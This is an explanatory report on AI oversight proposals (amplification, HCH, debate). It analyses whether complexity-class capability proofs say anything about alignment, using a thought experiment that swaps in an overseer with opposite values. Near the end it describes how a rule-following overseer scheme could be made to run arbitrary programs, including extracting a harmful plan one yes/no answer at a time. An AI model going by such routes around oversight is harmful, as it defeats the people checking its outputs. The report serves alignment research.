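# Whether a system built from a rule-following human overseer inherits the human's values

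## Background: amplification and the human who follows a procedure

Amplification is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that no person could judge alone. The designer breaks a hard task into many small steps, gives each step to a human or to a model that imitates one, and combines the results. Supporters hope that a system built from human decisions will keep human values while it becomes far more capable than any human. Researchers have proved theorems about how capable such systems could be. In most of those proofs, though, the human carries out a fixed mechanical procedure one step at a time and makes no decisions.

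Suppose a thousand people sit in a hall. Each receives a slip of paper with a row of symbols on it, applies one written rule ("if the third symbol is a circle, change it to a cross and pass the slip left; otherwise pass it right"), and waits for the next slip. When the slips stop moving, the pile gives the answer to a question, such as which of two towns should get a new hospital. Nobody in the hall has read the question. Some of them may care a great deal about hospitals, but the rule gave them no occasion to act on that concern. Whose values does the answer reflect? The people in the hall did all the work, but somebody else wrote the rule, and perhaps a third party filled in the first slip.

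### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the standard description of amplification. It involves a human expert H and a model X that is still learning. H receives a question, writes a subquestion that would help answer it, and gets an answer from a copy of X. H reads that answer and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, X), which should answer better than X alone.

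The second half is distillation. The designers collect the questions and the amplified system's answers, and train X to produce those answers directly, without the subquestions. X then imitates the amplified system but answers faster. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train another model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. In this report, "overseer" refers to both H and this model.

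The loop then repeats with the improved X. At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and the amplified system is no better than H. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then break a slightly harder question into simple ones, and X learns those answers too. In theory, the growth is fast. If H uses two copies of X in each round and the first X is useless, then after n rounds of perfect imitation X stands in for a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. That is one human after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. X need not reproduce the group's division of labour, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will often learn quite a different way of reaching the same answers.

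In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) explains the scheme by comparing it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned through a similar loop. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, a tree search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. The search is the amplification step, and it is a fixed, well-understood algorithm. Cotra says that amplification with a human is not necessarily an algorithm that anyone could write down once and apply repeatedly, because human decisions direct it. Her example is a personal assistant who sends one copy of the model to schedule meetings, another to order lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and then decides what to do with the results. Because each copy acts as a human assistant would, she hopes the whole system stays on the client's side. She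 lists this among the conditions the scheme needs, along with safe distillation and at least some humans being able to keep improving through delegation, but she does not claim to have shown that any of them holds.

Christiano and colleagues give the human an even larger role. The rules of Go settle whether AlphaGo Zero has won, but their scheme has no outside standard of success, so the human must supply one. What counts as a good answer is "only implicit" in how the human combines the replies. In their experiments, however, a hand-coded program replaced the human and did the decomposing. They tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, the model had to work out where an element ends up after many applications of the same shuffle, and the program split the repetitions in half. X learned all five tasks, with at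 worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Researchers still disagree about whether the approach could work. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) dismisses the amplification algorithms as too weak to matter for superintelligent AI, but tries to rescue another idea from the same research programme, an agent that does only what its human supervisor would approve of.

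### HCH, the limit of the loop

If the loop ran forever with perfect imitation, X would answer like a human who could consult other humans, each of whom could consult more humans, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that once X matches HCH, amplifying X again changes nothing. Reaching that point would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training, so HCH is something to study rather than build. If HCH itself would not respect human values, imitating it well would give little assurance that X would.

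An example with three levels is enough to show how amplification works. Its main question, whether a city should prefer transit design A or design B, and most of the subquestions come from an appendix by Christiano and colleagues.

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - How many people will ride each one, and can it carry them?
    - Which groups of users does each one serve badly?
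  - Which costs less in total?
    - What will each one cost to build and to maintain?
    - How should costs now weigh against costs in later decades?
  - What could go wrong with either?

Each line is handled by one human. Suppose the people at the lowest level report that A will carry more riders but leaves the eastern suburbs without a stop, and that A is more expensive to build but cheaper to maintain. Another, asked how to weigh present against future costs, replies that later decades should count almost as much as this one. The human on the cost question combines the last two replies and passes up "A costs slightly less". The human on usefulness passes up "A, except for the east", and the one on risks reports that A needs a difficult tunnel. The human at the top reads these three short messages and chooses, without ever having seen a construction estimate. The person who wrote the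 estimate doesn't know what the top human will decide about the east.

The people at some of these desks deal mostly with facts, but others have to judge what matters: how much the suburbs' loss counts, what risk a city may take with a tunnel, how patient it ought to be. Christiano and colleagues say their own example also requires value judgements, and they hope that X will learn these at the same time as it learns to do the rest. But a human at any of these desks could instead be following a card that reads "add up the scores and return the larger", and the tree would look the same from outside. Hubinger remarks that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they carry out.

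HCH comes in two versions, which differ in what the humans can send each other. In weak HCH, the messages are plain text of limited size. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers, which refer to stored text of any length, so a human can pass on a library without reading it.

### Debate

Debate is a related scheme that Irving, Christiano and Amodei came upon while trying to understand amplification better, and describe in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.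 The judge hears only one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones, and can rely on it only if each model would have attacked the weakest point it could find. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as something to test. Humans assemble an answer from parts in amplification and only pick a winner in debate, but in a proof, a fixed procedure can do either job.

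### Two meanings of "aligned"

The question of whether an amplified system would be aligned with its overseer can mean two things. One is whether the system shares the human's values, for example whether it gives the eastern suburbs the same weight as the human would. Christiano originally used "the alignment problem" in roughly this sense, for the problem of building AI systems that share human preferences. An amplification scheme has *value preservation* if the finished system acts on the same values as the humans it consists of.

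Christiano (2018) set out the narrower meaning in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*: an AI is aligned with a person H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment, for instance in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Christiano holds that an aligned AI can likewise make honest moral mistakes, and can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. It would still try to find out what H prefers, weighing how much the choice matters against how much being asked would annoy H.

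So an assistant that has a crude picture of H's values, and keeps trying to improve it, is aligned in the narrow sense but does not yet share those values. Christiano uses the narrow definition because the wider one includes many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He concedes that the narrow definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and he finds "what H wants" even more troublesome. In the hall with the pile of slips, for example, it is hard to say what, if anything, is trying to site a hospital.

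A third term is corrigibility. A corrigible system helps its user find and correct mistakes in it, keeps the user informed about what it is doing, and leaves the user in effective control. Christiano (2017) uses the word in this broad sense in *Corrigibility*. Respecting an off-switch is one narrow case of it.

### Four complexity classes

The theorems about amplification and debate are stated in terms of complexity classes, which they use to measure capability. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how fast the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, while exponential growth eventually overtakes every such power.

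| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve it in polynomial time. | Putting a stack of exam papers in alphabetical order |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time, however hard it is to find one. | Seating wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve it with polynomial memory, however long it takes. | Working out who wins at Go with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of turns |
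| EXP | A computer can solve it in exponential time. | Working out who wins at chess on ever larger boards, with no limit on the number of moves |

Each class contains the ones above it, and EXP is provably larger than P.

Irving and colleagues connect the classes to supervision by replacing the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, also called H. The system can solve the problems in P if H answers the questions itself, and those in NP if a model proposes an answer and H only checks it. In a debate, the models take turns making statements, and the first model wins if there is a statement x₀ such that, whatever the reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, after which H approves. For a question q, this condition is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every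 problem in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, shown here with small numbers. A model claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000 (there are 168). It must also give a count for each half of the range, and it answers 95 below 500 and 75 above. The opponent says the count for the upper half is false. The two keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge adds, subtracts and does one test, without having to form an opinion about the total. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies only, and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

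Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, applied the method to amplification. He defined a proposal as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, the human can follow some strategy that leads an optimally trained model to always answer correctly. The human need not be able to verify the answer. A theorem of this kind is a *capability proof*. Hubinger first showed that amplification with weak HCH reaches PSPACE, and then, in the follow-up *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), that it reaches EXP. The strategies in these proofs are exact instructions, in the simplest case for performing one step of an idealised computer. A human who executes them without discretion, like the people in the hall, is a *rule-following overseer*.

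### The order of the assessment

A reader with a proposal and its capability proof can start by writing down exactly what the human does in the proof, then ask whether a theorem of that kind implies anything about alignment, in either sense of the word. The proposal may well leave the human more freedom than the proof does, so the next step is to look for places in the actual scheme where the human can use judgement. Even if there are such places, good judgement by each human may not add up to good judgement in the whole tree. That depends largely on how much of the task each human sees.

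Corrigibility might survive even if the human's values do not, so it needs a separate check. Some newer proofs rely on human judgement instead of replacing it with a rule, and they need to be read differently. The last topic is the difference between a system that answers correctly and one whose answers anybody could safely act on.

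## Reading the proof: what the human is told to do

The human's instructions in a capability proof usually fit into a few lines. In Hubinger's proof that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, from *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the human follows two rules, both simple enough for a patient child. The rest of the proof shows that these rules are enough to reach PSPACE. The proof is short enough to go through in full, and the stronger results about HCH are variations on it.

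### The assumptions

Hubinger assumes that the human, H, can reliably solve any problem solvable in polynomial time (the class P) and nothing harder. He puts no limit on the model M or on the training that produces it. M may take exponential time or longer to answer a question, provided it reaches the lowest possible loss.

He also gives H *oracle access* to M during training, which means H can ask M a question and get the answer at once, however long M would really take to compute it. H spends time only on writing the question and reading the answer, while M does all the heavy computing. One commenter who worked through the proofs concluded that H could not stay within polynomial time without this access.

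Training pushes M to predict the answer that H would give with M's help. In slightly more standard notation than Hubinger's, the loss is

L(M) = −E<sub>q∼Q</sub> [ log P<sub>M</sub>( H(q, M) | q ) ].

Here q is a question drawn from a distribution Q over all possible questions, H(q, M) is H's answer to q when H can consult M, and P<sub>M</sub>(a | q) is the probability that M gives the answer a. The loss falls to zero only if M gives H's answer to every question with probability 1. Then M(q) = H(q, M) for every q, the fixed point that Christiano calls HCH. The possible questions include strings of symbols that nobody would ever think of asking, and the proof relies on those strings.

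### There exists a strategy

Hubinger's verb for the result is "accesses". A proposal accesses a complexity class C if the following holds for each yes-or-no problem in C, where l stands for the set of inputs whose answer is yes:

∀ l ∈ C, ∃ strategy for H, ∀ M optimal under that strategy, ∀ x: M(x) = "yes" exactly when x ∈ l.

In the definition, the strategy comes after the problem, so H may use a different strategy for each problem, and the proof may build the problem's solution into the strategy. The definition requires only that a suitable strategy exist, so a theorem of this form could be true even if no human would ever find the right strategy unaided.

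The next quantifier, "for every optimal M", limits the theorem to models that have learned to predict H perfectly. As one commenter put it, the theorem reduces trusting the model to trusting that it has reached the optimum.

### The two rules

The proof uses Turing machines, the idealised computers of complexity theory. A Turing machine has a strip of cells called the tape, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed list of states. A table of rules determines each step. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, it gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. The machine halts when it enters the state "accept" or the state "reject". For every problem in PSPACE, there is a machine that always halts with the right answer and uses only a polynomial number of cells.

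A snapshot of such a machine, called a configuration, consists of its state s, the symbol x under the head, and the strings L and R to the left and right of the head. Hubinger puts the original question p in front, so a message has the form p : s : L : x : R. H then does one of two things.

1. Given the question p alone, H asks M about the machine's starting configuration and repeats M's reply.
2. Given a configuration, H runs one step of the machine. If the machine accepts or rejects, H answers "accept" or "reject". Otherwise H asks M about the new configuration and repeats M's reply.

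Both rules take polynomial time. Copying the question takes time proportional to its length, n. Looking up a rule takes constant time, because the machine has the same number of states and symbols however long the question is. The slowest part is copying L and R. The proof depends on the memory limit here, because H could not copy an exponentially long tape in polynomial time.

The post has a small gap. Its first message has a blank tape, and p appears unchanged at the front of every message. Since the second rule never uses p, the machine would have no input to work on. The easiest fix is the textbook convention, used in both examples below, in which the machine starts with the input on the tape. The humans can then leave p out of their messages.

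### Why the answer comes out right

The proof is an induction on the number of steps the machine has left. If the machine is one step from halting, H runs that step, sees whether the machine accepts or rejects, and answers correctly without asking for help. An optimal M gives the same answer as H, so M is also correct.

Now suppose that M gives the correct answer for every configuration with i − 1 steps left, and let c be a configuration with i steps left. H runs one step to reach a configuration c′ and repeats M's answer for c′, so M(c) = H(c, M) = M(c′). That answer is correct for c′, because c′ has i − 1 steps left. It is also correct for c, because the machine passes through c′ on its way from c to halting. The starting configuration is a finite number of steps from halting, so M also answers the original question correctly.

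The induction works only if the machine halts. If a machine alternates forever between two configurations, a and b, H answers a by repeating M's answer to b, and answers b by repeating M's answer to a. M can answer "accept" to both or "reject" to both, and its loss is zero either way. Perfect training makes M consistent with H, but it makes M's answers correct only if every chain of questions ends. Hubinger's proof meets this condition because it starts from a machine that always halts.

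### Six humans and the number 1011

A very small machine can check whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. It has two working states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Its head moves right at every step. The machine switches state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. When the head reaches a blank cell, the machine accepts if its state is "even" and rejects if it is "odd".

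The human at the top is asked whether 1011 has an even number of ones. They write down the starting configuration and pass it to human 1.

| Human | State | Left of head | Under head | Right of head | Steps left | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | (nothing) | 1 | 011 | 5 | Switches to "odd", passes on |
| 2 | odd | 1 | 0 | 11 | 4 | Keeps "odd", passes on |
| 3 | odd | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Switches to "even", passes on |
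| 4 | even | 101 | 1 | (nothing) | 2 | Switches to "odd", passes on |
| 5 | odd | 1011 | blank | (nothing) | 1 | Answers "reject" |

"Reject" then goes back up the line from human 5 to the human at the top, who reports that the number of ones is not even. There are three ones, so this is correct.

In the comparison of two transit designs, people split a question into several parts and weighed the replies. Here each person asks a single subquestion and repeats the reply word for word, so the humans form a chain instead of a tree. The chain would run the same way if every slip and rule card said "red" and "blue" in place of "even" and "odd". But it depends on everyone being exact. If human 3 absent-mindedly writes "odd", human 4 will switch it to "even" and human 5 will accept.

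After training, an optimal M answers the top question directly, so nobody needs to run the chain. The six humans appear only in the argument for why its answer is right.

### Two hundred million humans

Counting ones is easy enough for one person, and the scheme becomes interesting when the chain is long. Take a machine with 10 states (not counting "accept" and "reject"), 2 symbols and 20 cells of tape. It can be in any of the 10 states, with its head over any of the 20 cells, and the tape can hold any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings. That makes

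10 × 20 × 2²⁰ = 209,715,200

configurations. A machine that halts never visits the same configuration twice, because it would do the same thing the second time as the first, and so go round for ever. The longest possible chain is therefore about 2.1 × 10⁸ humans, one for each configuration. A particular machine may well stop much sooner.

If each human took one second, a chain of that length would take more than six and a half years. Each person handles one line of text, which contains a state, twenty symbols and a mark showing the position of the machine's head. None of them needs to know the question, and most could not work it out from their line, because the machine may have overwritten its input long before.

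Doubling the tape to 40 cells adds 20 characters to each message and raises the number of possible configurations to about 4.4 × 10¹⁴, more than 50,000 times the population of the Earth. The scheme is powerful because the messages stay short enough for a polynomial-time human while the number of humans grows exponentially. The usual proof that PSPACE lies inside EXP relies on the same count. A machine with nᵏ cells has only exponentially many configurations, so it must halt within exponential time. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark based on a textbook on randomised algorithms, contains a proof of that inclusion and the formal definitions.

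### Asking about one cell at a time

The two rules fail for EXP because a machine that runs for exponentially many steps can also fill exponentially many cells, which makes L and R too long for any message H could read. With 2⁴⁰ steps, the tape might hold about a trillion symbols. But a step number is still easy to write down, since even the last one, 1,099,511,627,776, has only 13 digits.

A commenter on the original post used this to sketch a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP. The humans would ask each other only whether a given cell held a given symbol at a given time, and whether the head was there. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a similar proof, which he published in his follow-up post with some help from Sam Eisenstat. He had first found the argument for a different proposal, AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what H will conclude and another offers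 arguments to shift the prediction. In that proof, H's strategy lists the only arguments H will listen to.

For weak HCH, Hubinger first picks a function f(n) that H can compute, such that the machine always halts within f(n) steps. If the machine halts earlier, it stays in its final state. The strategy has five cases, given here with the input on the tape.

| Question | Meaning | What H does |
|---|---|---|
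| p | Is the answer to p yes? | Asks for the state after f(n) steps and answers accordingly |
| p : 0 | What are the state and the symbol under the head at the start? | Gives the starting state and the first symbol of the input |
| p : i | What are they after i steps? | Asks for the state after i − 1 steps, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side, then applies one rule |
| p : 0 : j | Which symbol is j cells from the head at the start? | Looks it up in p |
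| p : i : j | Which symbol is j cells from the head after i steps? | Works out how the head has just moved and asks what the same cell held one step earlier |

In the parity machine example, someone who receives "p : 4" has to say what state the machine is in after four steps. Others report that after three steps the state was "even" and the head was over a 1, with a 1 to its left and a blank to its right. A machine in "even" that reads a 1 switches to "odd" and moves right, so the head is now over the blank. The reply is therefore "odd, blank", which matches the fifth row of the trace.

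The last case has an exception. If the machine has just written to the cell in question, H must return the new symbol. In the follow-up post, H mistakenly returns the old one, but a reader can correct this in one line.

This time the humans form a tree, because each question about a step leads to three questions about the step before. The number of humans at least doubles with every step of the machine, so a run of 100 steps takes more than 10³⁰ of them. Most answer a question that someone else in the tree also received, since there are at most 10,201 different questions about such a run. A trained M needs consistent answers only to these different questions. Each human still only applies one rule or looks up one letter of the input, and doesn't need to understand the sentence the letter comes from.

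Hubinger extends the result to two other schemes by adding a small calculation. In approval-based amplification, H scores M's answers and M learns to get high scores. H can work out what answer the strategy above would give and score M by how close it came. In recursive reward modelling, one model learns to predict H's scores and another learns to maximise the prediction, and H can score answers in the same way. A proposal that rewards answers instead of imitating them may therefore still have H following the same rules.

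These results are all lower bounds, so a scheme shown to reach EXP might be more powerful.

### Pointers, and every problem a computer can decide

Strong HCH lifts the restriction on memory in another way, by allowing messages to contain pointers, so a human can hand over a tape of any length without copying it. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger stores the tape as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each item holds one symbol and a pointer to the next item, further from the head.

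Human 3 in the parity trace would then receive the state "odd", the symbol 1 and two pointers. To move the head right, this human adds a new item containing a 1 to the front of the left-hand list and follows the other pointer to find the next symbol. This takes the same short time however long the tape is, and only the work of copying p grows with the problem.

The humans can therefore carry out any computation that eventually halts, however much time or memory it takes. The problems that such computations can decide form the class R, for "recursive", which is far larger than EXP. R includes the problem of deciding whether a statement about the whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication is true. Some procedures for this always finish, but every known procedure needs more than exponential time on the hardest cases. R does not include the halting problem, which is to determine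 whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The proof also needs pointers that nobody can tamper with, because H never reads most of what they point to. The step from PSPACE to R requires no new skill or decision from H. The whole increase in power comes from the format of the messages.

### The debate theorem of 2018

Hubinger took his method from Irving and colleagues, who had proved two years earlier that debate reaches PSPACE. Their theorem has the same order of quantifiers as his. For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because the judge comes from a textbook result. Every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking who wins some game of polynomial length, and the judge is the procedure that decides who has won.

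They also matched the lower complexity classes to training methods, pairing P with supervised learning and NP with single-agent reinforcement learning. Each further turn of debate moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A debate, like HCH, can settle what a Turing machine will do. Suppose two debaters disagree about the outcome of the 209,715,200-step run. The first states the machine's configuration at the halfway point, and the two keep halving the disputed stretch, as in the count of primes. After at most 28 halvings, they are arguing about a single step. The judge looks up one rule and declares a winner. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for deterministic processes, in which each configuration has exactly one successor.

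HCH needs up to 2.1 × 10⁸ humans who each apply one rule, while debate needs one human who applies one rule once. Debate needs fewer humans because its two models search for the disputed step, and the theorem assumes that they search perfectly. The problems that debate can efficiently decide form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the input's length but not its content. For these problems, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge must make grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

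### Is the polynomial-time human meant literally?

No human can solve every problem in P. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, readers argued about whether Hubinger's assumption was an analogy or a literal claim that the proofs depend on.

One commenter took the proof literally and concluded that the existing safety arguments for schemes such as HCH and debate do not show that anything people could actually build is safe. Those arguments are about perfectly trained models. The commenter reasoned that with such models the schemes would solve problems outside P, and since nobody can build machines that do this in practice, nobody can build the models either. Someone pointed out that this assumes P is smaller than PSPACE, which almost all theorists believe but nobody had proved at the time. Hubinger's later result makes the assumption unnecessary for HCH, since EXP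 is provably larger than P.

Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that P only stands in for what the human can do. Read that way, the commenter's first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build machines that solve problems H cannot solve, which Shah found much less plausible. He cited Irving and colleagues, who had replaced "fuzzy humans" with an algorithm to gain intuition. The commenter answered that Hubinger's post seemed to be meant literally, and that a search for "analog" found no matches in the post itself.

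Shah then pointed out that, on the literal reading, humans can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, so no machine can ever solve a problem that humans can't. At least one of the two premises must be false, and Shah thought the one about humans was plainly wrong. He could solve any logic puzzle of a certain type (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) if it had fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but he could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. A complexity class limits how the work grows as problems get larger, which doesn't determine what a person can solve with limited time and attention.

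The usual excuse for the idealisation is that P roughly matches the problems people can solve in practice. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes P, roughly speaking, as the problems that someone can solve in a reasonable amount of time. But another commenter noticed a second way the match fails. A problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody has found one. A program that already contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can print it in constant time, but nobody in 1900 had a proof to put in the program. This objection applies to the strategies too, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable rule card exists for each problem, but someone still has to write it.

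Hubinger took a middle position. He wrote that he had assumed what he needed to make the proofs work, and he thought it reasonable to read them as something like analogies that show how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about perfectly trained models do not automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, but it meant that researchers would have to find guarantees that hold even for imperfectly trained models.

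Neither reading gives the human more to do. On the literal reading, the proof requires far less of H than Hubinger assumes, because H only looks up rules and copies messages and never has to solve an arbitrary problem in P. A careful person could do this with a tape of 20 cells but no one could with a tape of a billion, and the theorem has to cover both.

The proofs are better read as analogies, but this makes their details matter more, because an analogy is useful only to the extent that real systems work in a similar way. Shah valued these theorems as he valued convergence proofs for learning algorithms: checking the idealised case gives some confidence in the messier version people use. But he found Hubinger's proofs less compelling than the one for debate. In the debate proof, two players narrow a disagreement until a judge can settle it, which is also why people hope real debates will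 favour honesty. The HCH proofs simulate Turing machines, and Shah did not expect any of the schemes to work like that in practice.

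## Testing whether the proof says anything about alignment

Hubinger's rules require only that the human be careful, and a careful person may want almost anything. This suggests testing any capability proof by replacing the human with someone who has the opposite values but follows the same procedure, then checking whether the output changes. The test is this report's own and does not come from the literature on amplification.

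### Swapping the overseer

Suppose a flood has cut off forty villages, and a rescue service asks whether its six boats can reach all of them before dark. A computer can answer this by trying one schedule after another, reusing the same small memory, so the problem is in PSPACE and Hubinger's strategy applies. Ruth, who wants everyone rescued, sits at one of the desks, where she looks up a rule, changes one symbol and passes on the slip. If Carl, who would be glad to see the villages drown, sat at her desk and followed the rules, he would change the same symbol and pass on the same slip. Even with someone like Carl at every desk, the answer would be "yes" exactly when the boats can reach every village before dark.

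We can also keep Ruth and change the card. The new card gives the steps of a program that works out whether sinking two of the boats could strand ten villages. Ruth follows it as faithfully as she followed the first and may not notice the difference, so the answer depends on the card rather than on who follows it.

The same point is easy to state in symbols. Let H and G be overseers with opposite values who follow the same strategy. Then H(q, M) = G(q, M) for every question q and every model M, so both produce the same loss and the same optimal models. If S stands for the strategy and V for the overseer's values, then

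P(M | S, V) = P(M | S).

Once we know the strategy, we learn nothing more about the model from the overseer's values. This is true even when training is imperfect. Ruth and Carl produce the same training examples, so the same training run on either set gives the same model.

The condition "once we know the strategy" matters because if Ruth had written the card herself, it might reveal a great deal about what she wants, and a system that followed it might serve her well. But in a capability proof, whoever proves the theorem chooses the card to fit a problem.

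The test also applies to the narrower sense of alignment, in which a model is aligned if it is trying to do what the overseer wants. Ruth wants a true answer about the boats. Carl may want one too, for his own reasons, and the model gives both the same answer. The theorem establishes only what the model answers, and a model could give correct answers from any motive.

To test a proof, a reader can ask of each instruction whether Ruth and Carl could both obey it and still write different messages. They could if told to "say which of these losses is worse", but not if told to "look up the rule for this state and this symbol". Some recent proofs separate the two kinds of instruction. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) represents a set of instructions as a Turing machine, and questions that call for human judgement as the machine's queries to an oracle.

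If the swap makes no difference, any evidence that the system shares or respects Ruth's values has to come from somewhere other than the proof. That doesn't make the system dangerous. The answer about the boats is correct, and the rescue service can use it.

### Could the overseer refuse?

Ruth is a person, and she might stop if she thought the work would do harm. So a chain of decent people might be safer than a chain of Carls, even with the same card.

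The longest chain for the 20-cell machine had 209,715,200 steps. Suppose each human refuses with probability ε, independently of the others, and a refusal travels back up the line like any other answer. The run then finishes with probability (1 − ε)<sup>209,715,200</sup>.

| Chance of refusing at each step | Expected refusals if nobody stopped the run | Probability that the run finishes |
|---|---|---|
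| 10⁻⁹ | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 21 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 210 | about 10⁻⁹¹ |

Someone who did one step per second nonstop would refuse about once in 32 years at the rate in the first row, and about once every twelve days at the rate in the last row. The run would practically never finish at the last row's rate, even though that person still seems very obedient.

Training does not remove the problem, because a model that imitates these humans perfectly also learns to refuse as often as they do. Its chance of answering with i steps left is (1 − ε) times its chance with i − 1 steps left, which gives the same formula. At a refusal rate of one in a million, the trained model would refuse the top question almost every time.

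The designers could respond to each refusal by handing the slip to someone else. If people refuse at random, this works, since two people will rarely refuse the same slip, but it also means that a refusal doesn't stop anything. If everybody refuses the same slip because of what is on it, asking again is useless, and the scheme no longer solves the problem it was proved to solve. The proof assumes that H carries out the strategy, so its guarantee doesn't hold if people use their discretion often enough to change the result.

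It is also unclear how Ruth could tell what to refuse from a single line of symbols. To know whether the line leads to harm, she would need to know what the remaining steps will do, and people built the chain because nobody could work that out alone. The rules may not help her either. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning one table of rules can run any program stored on the tape. With such a machine, Ruth's card is the same whether the program schedules boats or selects boats to sink.

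*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which two debaters face one question after another and learn only from a judge's verdicts. Up to k of those verdicts may be wrong in any way, so the result applies whether the judge errs because of scruples or tiredness. For every constant d greater than 1, there are cases in which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown an answer after each guess, a suitable method's error rate eventually falls to about the rate at which those answers are wrong, but in debate it may never fall that low.

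The table above also assumes that the chance of a refusal does not depend on earlier events. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in a real dialogue, a model's answers can steer which questions come next, so any bound on how often the human goes wrong has to hold after every possible history.

### Problems with an answer fixed in advance

The definition of "accesses" begins with a yes-or-no problem that already includes its right answers. For example, whether 1011 has an even number of ones doesn't depend on who is asking. But "Which transit design should the city build?" has no right answer until somebody decides how much each consideration counts.

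Suppose design A would carry 50,000 riders a day and leave 6,000 residents without a stop, while B would carry 44,000 and leave out 1,000. We could score each design by giving one point for each rider and subtracting w points for each resident left out. With w = 1, A wins by 44,000 to 43,000. With w = 2, B wins by 42,000 to 38,000. Both choices of w give valid problems in P, and a capability proof covers both equally. Choosing between them is the part that requires a view about the eastern suburbs, and it happens before the proof starts.

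Research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, usually starts by assuming that a function encodes our true preferences. Lechner and colleagues describe a function f that takes the state of the world and returns the desired action, and that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. Under that assumption, doing the right thing means computing f. Anyone who doubts that people have such a function, or who thinks that people work out what they want partly by deliberating, will find the most important step missing.

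In their model, the judge's values do have some influence. Each valid judging procedure defines exactly one function as the truth, and the debaters must work out from the verdicts which procedure the judge is using. If Ruth and Carl judged by different procedures, the debaters might learn different answers. But the procedure must fix the answer to every case before the first debate, including cases where Ruth would be unsure what she thinks.

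### A scheme that can run any program

The results about HCH are lower bounds on what it can do, whereas a safety guarantee would have to rule out harmful behavior. To prove capability, it is enough that one suitable strategy exists for each problem. For safety, we would want to know that the system does no serious harm under any strategy people might follow, including a careless one or one that someone secretly introduced.

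By that standard, a stronger capability theorem is slightly bad news. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, so for every program that always halts there is a card that makes the humans carry it out. Each answer is only a yes or no, but if a program would print a plan for poisoning a reservoir, we can recover the plan by asking whether the first letter is an A, then whether it is a B, and so on through the whole text. Another card could make the humans run the decision procedure of an AI system that nobody would want to release.

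No general method can check every card beforehand if the cards can encode arbitrary programs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that deciding whether an agent will ever do harm is at least as hard as the halting problem. The proof builds an agent that simulates a program step by step, so that a test for eventual harm would also reveal whether the program halts. Giving the tester an oversight oracle doesn't help, because the tester still can't solve the halting problem for programs that can consult the same oracle.

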